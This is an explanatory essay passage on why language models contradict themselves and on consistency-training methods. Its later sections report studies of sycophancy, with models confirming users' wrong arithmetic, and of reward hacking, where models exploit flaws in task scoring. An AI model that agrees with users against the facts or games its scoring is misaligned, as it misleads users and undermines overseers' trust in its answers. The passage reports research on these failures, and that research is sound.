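The missing term matters only while the network still makes mistakes. The sum of logarithms is largest when the network gives every right answer a probability of 100%, and a network that did this would be consistent without φ. On this view, contradictions are leftover error, and larger models trained on more data will gradually lose them. This is the strongest objection to blaming the training objective, and recent models give it some support. OpenAI's o4-mini contradicted itself in at most 3.1% of Gu and Chen's families of logic questions.

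Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may emerge from ordinary training at scale, but only if the process that generated the data has certain regularities, the model is expressive enough to capture them, and the training data covers enough cases. They doubt the last condition most. Developers are probably close to using up the text they can easily collect, yet models still contradict themselves about facts and change their answers to suit the user.

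This doubt is reasonable but not decisive, since developers can also generate new training questions automatically or let a model reason for longer. Coverage is clearly a problem in some cases, such as the reversal failures, where a fact may appear in only one order in all the available text.

The objection also doesn't address how many contradictions a network has while it still makes errors. When Li and colleagues trained BERT with the symmetry penalty, violations fell to about a twelfth of their previous number while accuracy stayed almost the same. Networks with the same number of errors can therefore have many contradictions or few, as networks A and B do, and ordinary training doesn't favor either kind.

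Finally, the objection works only if the target answers are consistent. If a body of text gives two birth years for the same writer, a perfect model of that text will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other.

### Cues tied to the form of a question

Gaps in the training data matter because a network can fit the data with a rule that fails elsewhere. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis call such a rule a *shortcut*. They describe a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but failed when the stars and moons swapped positions, because it had learned to tell them apart by position. A rule based on shape would have fit the training pictures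 no better, so nothing in the training favoured it.

In a more serious case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image. It based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there, and was much less accurate on X-rays from new hospitals.

A shortcut leads to contradictions only when the network uses different cues for different questions. If the first network also answered yes/no questions and used position for all of them, it would call a misplaced star a moon and then answer "yes" to "Is this a moon?", so its answers would be wrong but consistent. A network could contradict itself if, for instance, it looked at the picture when asked "How many birds?" but leaned towards "yes" whenever a question started with "Are there".

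The results of retraining on implied questions fit this account, since most of the improvement on program-generated questions did not carry over to questions that crowd workers wrote. This evidence is indirect, though, because Ribeiro and colleagues measured only the networks' answers and did not identify the cues.

### A fresh computation for every question

A language model normally has no access to its answers from other conversations. It computes each answer from its parameters and the text in the current conversation, so if two questions trigger different computations, nothing ensures that the answers agree.

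In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers are more consistent when it can see its other answers. They asked six language models whether an AI system's replies broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. A reply that breaks any one rule also violates the set as a whole. When a model gave a verdict on every rule and then judged the whole set in the same response, its overall verdict almost always matched its individual verdicts. When it judged each rule in a separate request, those verdicts conflicted with its verdict on the whole set in roughly 40% to 80% of 500 conversations, depending on the model.

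In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified this reply as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice. When it checked the same reply against all the rules at once, it classified the reply as breaking none of them.

The agreement within a single response is partly trivial, because the model has just written the list that its overall verdict must match. False alarms could also explain some of the disagreement between requests. If each separate verdict had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, 44% of conversations would have at least one among their 57 verdicts. But such false alarms should be about as common whether the model judges the rules separately or sees the whole set. Instead, the models' verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed significantly,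 and they were nearly always more lenient when the model saw the whole set.

Some of this leniency may be legitimate, because lawyers also interpret a rule in light of the rules around it. Liao and colleagues reduced the disagreement by rewriting the rules without changing the model, which suggests that unclear rules cause part of it.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, studied how added words affect a network's internal activity. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions with a remark in favour of a wrong answer, and the model resisted the suggestion 49% of the time. They then recorded the network's internal activity on each question without the remark and copied it into the network while it processed the version with the remark. The model resisted 86% of the time when they did this at every layer, and 65% of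 the time when they did it at only one layer.

The 86% is unsurprising because replacing the activity at every layer is close to asking the plain question. The 65% is more informative because replacing the activity at one layer achieved less than half of the full improvement, which suggests that the remark influences the answer by several routes.

This experiment does not show that the two wordings draw on different stored facts. The best evidence for separate storage comes from Coda-Forno and colleagues, who compared a network's activity for a fact and for its reverse, but it is not conclusive.

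Separate storage would also make it harder to say what a model believes. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) give the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered "yes" to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but "no" to "Does a sparrow have feet?" They treat each answer as expressing a belief and point out that when answers conflict, it is hard to tell which belief is the model's "true" one.

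Macaw's answers about sparrows fit two explanations. It may have stored the fact that sparrows have feet and failed to retrieve it, or it may have only associations that different questions trigger, with no single view of sparrows. For some facts, failed retrieval is the better explanation, since GPT-5 recalled many more of them after reasoning. Chawla and colleagues' results on preferences fit the second explanation better, because a mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's choices at least as well as one ranking did.

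### Reconciling answers afterwards

If the problem is that separate computations never meet, comparing their results should help even without retraining. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with a program called ConCoRD. It works in three steps:

- The model being corrected lists one or more candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
- A second network, trained on natural language inference, judges whether pairs of candidate answers entail or contradict one another.
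- A solver picks one answer per question so that the whole set scores as high as possible.

The program scores a set of chosen answers by multiplying together p/(1 − p) for each answer, where p is the answer's probability. For each relation that the answers break, it also multiplies the score by 1 − q, where q is the second network's confidence in the relation. A setting tuned in advance determines how much weight the relations get relative to the model's own probabilities.

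Suppose a model gives the capital of Afghanistan as Tbilisi with 55% probability and Kabul with 45%, and the capital of Georgia as Tbilisi with 90%. The second network assigns a 95% probability that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both. Choosing Tbilisi twice scores 1.22 × 9 × 0.05, or about 0.55. Choosing Kabul and Tbilisi scores 0.82 × 9, or about 7.4, so the program changes the first answer to Kabul.

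Mitchell and colleagues tested the program on yes/no questions such as whether a lion can drink liquids. For the larger of two versions of Macaw, the conditional violation rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3%, and accuracy rose from 0.855 to 0.931 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for most right answers being "no". On ConVQA's questions about photographs, the LXMERT network's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6%.

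Because ConCoRD does not change the model's parameters, these gains suggest that the model's other answers already contained the information needed to correct many of its wrong ones. But the second network also contributes its own knowledge, so not all of the improvement came from the model.

Comparing the model's confidence in each answer seems important. When Tascon-Morales and colleagues always reversed the second answer in a conflicting pair, consistency rose but accuracy fell by almost ten points. ConCoRD usually keeps the answer in which the model is more confident, which helps only if confident answers are more often right. For a single question, it can compare the answer with a relevant sentence instead of another answer. Mitchell and colleagues gave ConCoRD one sentence per factual question, taken from a document that contained the answer. The largest of three models' score for overlap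 with the right answer then rose from 0.332 to 0.351, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Systematic and random error

Some contradictions would disappear if a model gave the same answer every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random in this sense. They use the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how much its answers on single runs scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error.

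Suppose the right answer to a yes/no question is "yes". A model that outputs "yes" in 60% of runs has a squared error of 0.40, of which 0.16 is bias² and 0.24 is variance, so 60% of its error is random. A model that outputs "yes" in only 10% of runs has a squared error of 0.90, of which 0.81 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so 10% of its error is random. The second model is much worse, but its mistakes are more predictable.

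Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually asking each question at least 30 times. The tests included exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random.

Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers compared runs on the same question. On a science exam, runs with longer-than-median reasoning had a clearly larger random share than shorter runs, though they were about equally accurate. Allowing a model more reasoning, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

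Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on MMLU exam questions of every difficulty. The random share of the error also fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, although that trend is noisy. A level or rising share means that systematic error shrank at least as fast as random error, so the larger models did not necessarily have more random error in total.

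These figures slightly overstate run-to-run variation on the two exams, because the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs. More importantly, the split applies to one question at a time, so it does not measure contradictions between questions. The bird questions show how both kinds of error can cause contradictions. If a model gets each of the two questions right in 60% of runs, independently, then its two answers in a single run contradict each other 48% of the time, and taking the most common answer to each question removes the contradiction. If it gets the count right in 90% of runs and the yes/no question right in 10%, its answers in a single run contradict each other 82% of the time, and taking the most common answers does not remove the contradiction.

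Averaging many runs can therefore test whether contradictions are due to chance, because any that survive must have a systematic cause. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 runs, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten forecasts per question, which should remove about two-thirds of the random scatter, but it removed only 42% of one kind of violation. Fluri and colleagues likewise found that randomness explained only a small part of the large differences between forecasts for reworded questions. Chance causes some contradictions, but in forecasting it seems to be a minor cause.

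### Answers that follow the user's view

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Pres and colleagues treat it as a failure of *invariance*, the rule that an irrelevant change to a question should leave the answer unchanged. Here the irrelevant change is in the user's stated opinion. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions.

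Researchers trace sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users, partly to training on human approval. People rate a model's answers or choose between them, and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it was too sycophantic.

This cause is a more basic problem for the view that scale will remove contradictions. Suppose raters always prefer agreement. The highest-rated answer to "I think it's A, what do you think?" is then A, and the highest-rated answer to "I think it's B, what do you think?" is B. A model that learned this target perfectly would contradict itself whenever two users disagreed, and more data and a larger model would only bring it closer to the target. Real raters also value correct answers, so training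 rewards a mixture of correctness and agreement, but it still partly rewards contradictions. Consistent with this, Irpan and colleagues cite earlier findings that sycophancy increases with model size and with training to follow instructions.

Models can become sycophantic without being rewarded for approval. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) starts with models trained on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. In these conversations the proposed answer was always right, and the model confirmed it. After this training, models also confirmed wrong answers. They had learned to agree with the user, which fitted the training conversations as well as checking the arithmetic did.

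### Training a model to match its own answers

Irpan and colleagues trained models to give the same answer with and without the user's opinion. They used a method called *bias-augmented consistency training*, or BCT, which had appeared in earlier work. The model first answers a plain question, and the researchers save this answer, y. They then add a cue to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to produce y anyway. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the penalty as

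−Σ log π_θ(y | x),

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer and the sum covers the versions of the question with cues.

Apart from the minus sign, this formula looks like ordinary training on single answers, but y comes from the model's own answer to another version of the question. Training can therefore compare answers without a separate consistency term, as long as one answer supplies the target for another.

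A second method, *activation consistency training* (ACT), aims at the same result by penalising differences between the network's internal activity on the two versions of the prompt. It compares activity only on the words that both versions share at the end, and the penalty does not use the model's answers.

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT made the models resist wrong suggestions more often and did not lower their accuracy on plain MMLU questions. On the two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose by about two standard errors. ACT reduced sycophancy about as much as BCT did. Training on answers from the older GPT-3.5-turbo gave worse results than BCT on every model, except that the two tied on sycophancy for the smallest model.

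These results support the idea that the original training lacked comparison between answers. BCT uses only answers the model could already give, so it cannot have worked by supplying missing facts. The improvement carried over to an exam that was not in the training, but that test used the same general kind of cue, a suggested answer, so it doesn't show that the models would also become more consistent about reversed facts or negations.

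*CC-LEARN* (2025) trains a model on groups of similar questions and bases much of the reward on its accuracy across each group. The share of groups in which the model got at least four of six questions right rose by about 5 to 10 percentage points, and the share with at least five right rose by about 3 to 8 points. Because the reward and the test both count right answers, these gains could come from greater accuracy as well as greater consistency.

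### Agreement on the wrong answer

A reward for agreement alone has an easy solution, which is to give the same answer to everything. The methods described in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) show why. A model answers a question many times, and its reward is

Σ p̂(y) log p̂(y),

where p̂(y) is the share of runs that end in answer y. This is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Take the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. If eight runs out of ten give 7 and two give 14, the reward is about −0.50. If all ten give 14, it is 0, the highest possible value.

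In practice, such rewards have improved models' reasoning, probably because the most common answer is often right. But neither these rewards nor those that compare different questions guarantee that a model is trained towards the truth. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT only to agree across rewordings, it became much more consistent but far less accurate.

Less extreme solutions can be undesirable too. *Self-CTRL* rewards a model when the rule it states predicts what it does. If a model claims to refuse certain requests but complies with one, training can make it refuse or make it state a weaker rule. Either change earns the reward, and someone still has to decide which is better. Liao and colleagues faced the same choice when they trained a model to make its verdict on a whole set of rules match its verdicts on single rules. They say training in the other direction would have been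 equally valid.

To avoid useless solutions, Pres and colleagues recommend combining the consistency reward with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. These precautions work better against empty answers than against bad habits, because a model may already have a consistent bad habit before the training starts. Pres and colleagues also warn that consistency training could make a model too rigid for tasks where the answer should depend on context.

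Africa and Mani tested this with models they had deliberately made to behave badly, including the sycophantic ones that confirmed wrong arithmetic. They applied seven kinds of consistency training, among them BCT and ACT. ACT raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only two of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in seven of 20 runs, so the average increase could be due to chance. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of 174 runs.

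This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. An ordinary model usually answers the plain question well, so training it to copy that answer spreads good behaviour. Africa and Mani started with models so sycophantic that even their answers to plain questions often showed it, so the training spread sycophancy.

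The result also shows why "more consistent" means little without a stated rule. A model that replies "Yes, that's right" to everyone is consistent if the rule is that every user should get the same reply. But if one user proposes 14 and another proposes 7 as the answer to the same question, the two replies contradict each other.

But both methods sharply reduced another bad habit, *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring. ACT lowered it by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens habits that are stable across versions of a question and weakens erratic ones. In their models, reward hacking took many forms, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement.

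In a control experiment, training the models on their own most probable answers, without comparing any, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, about as much as some of the milder consistency methods did. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 7.8 points under a method that had the model revise its own drafts. Some of the benefit therefore came from retraining itself, but the increase in sycophancy seems to depend on how the consistency methods choose or revise answers.

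The danger was also much smaller for models that had already learned to follow instructions. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama 3.1 models, but changed it by an average of −0.2 points in the versions that developers had trained further with human feedback. Training on human feedback can thus encourage sycophancy in one setting and protect against its growth in another. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy before they train for consistency, and to test the model again afterwards.
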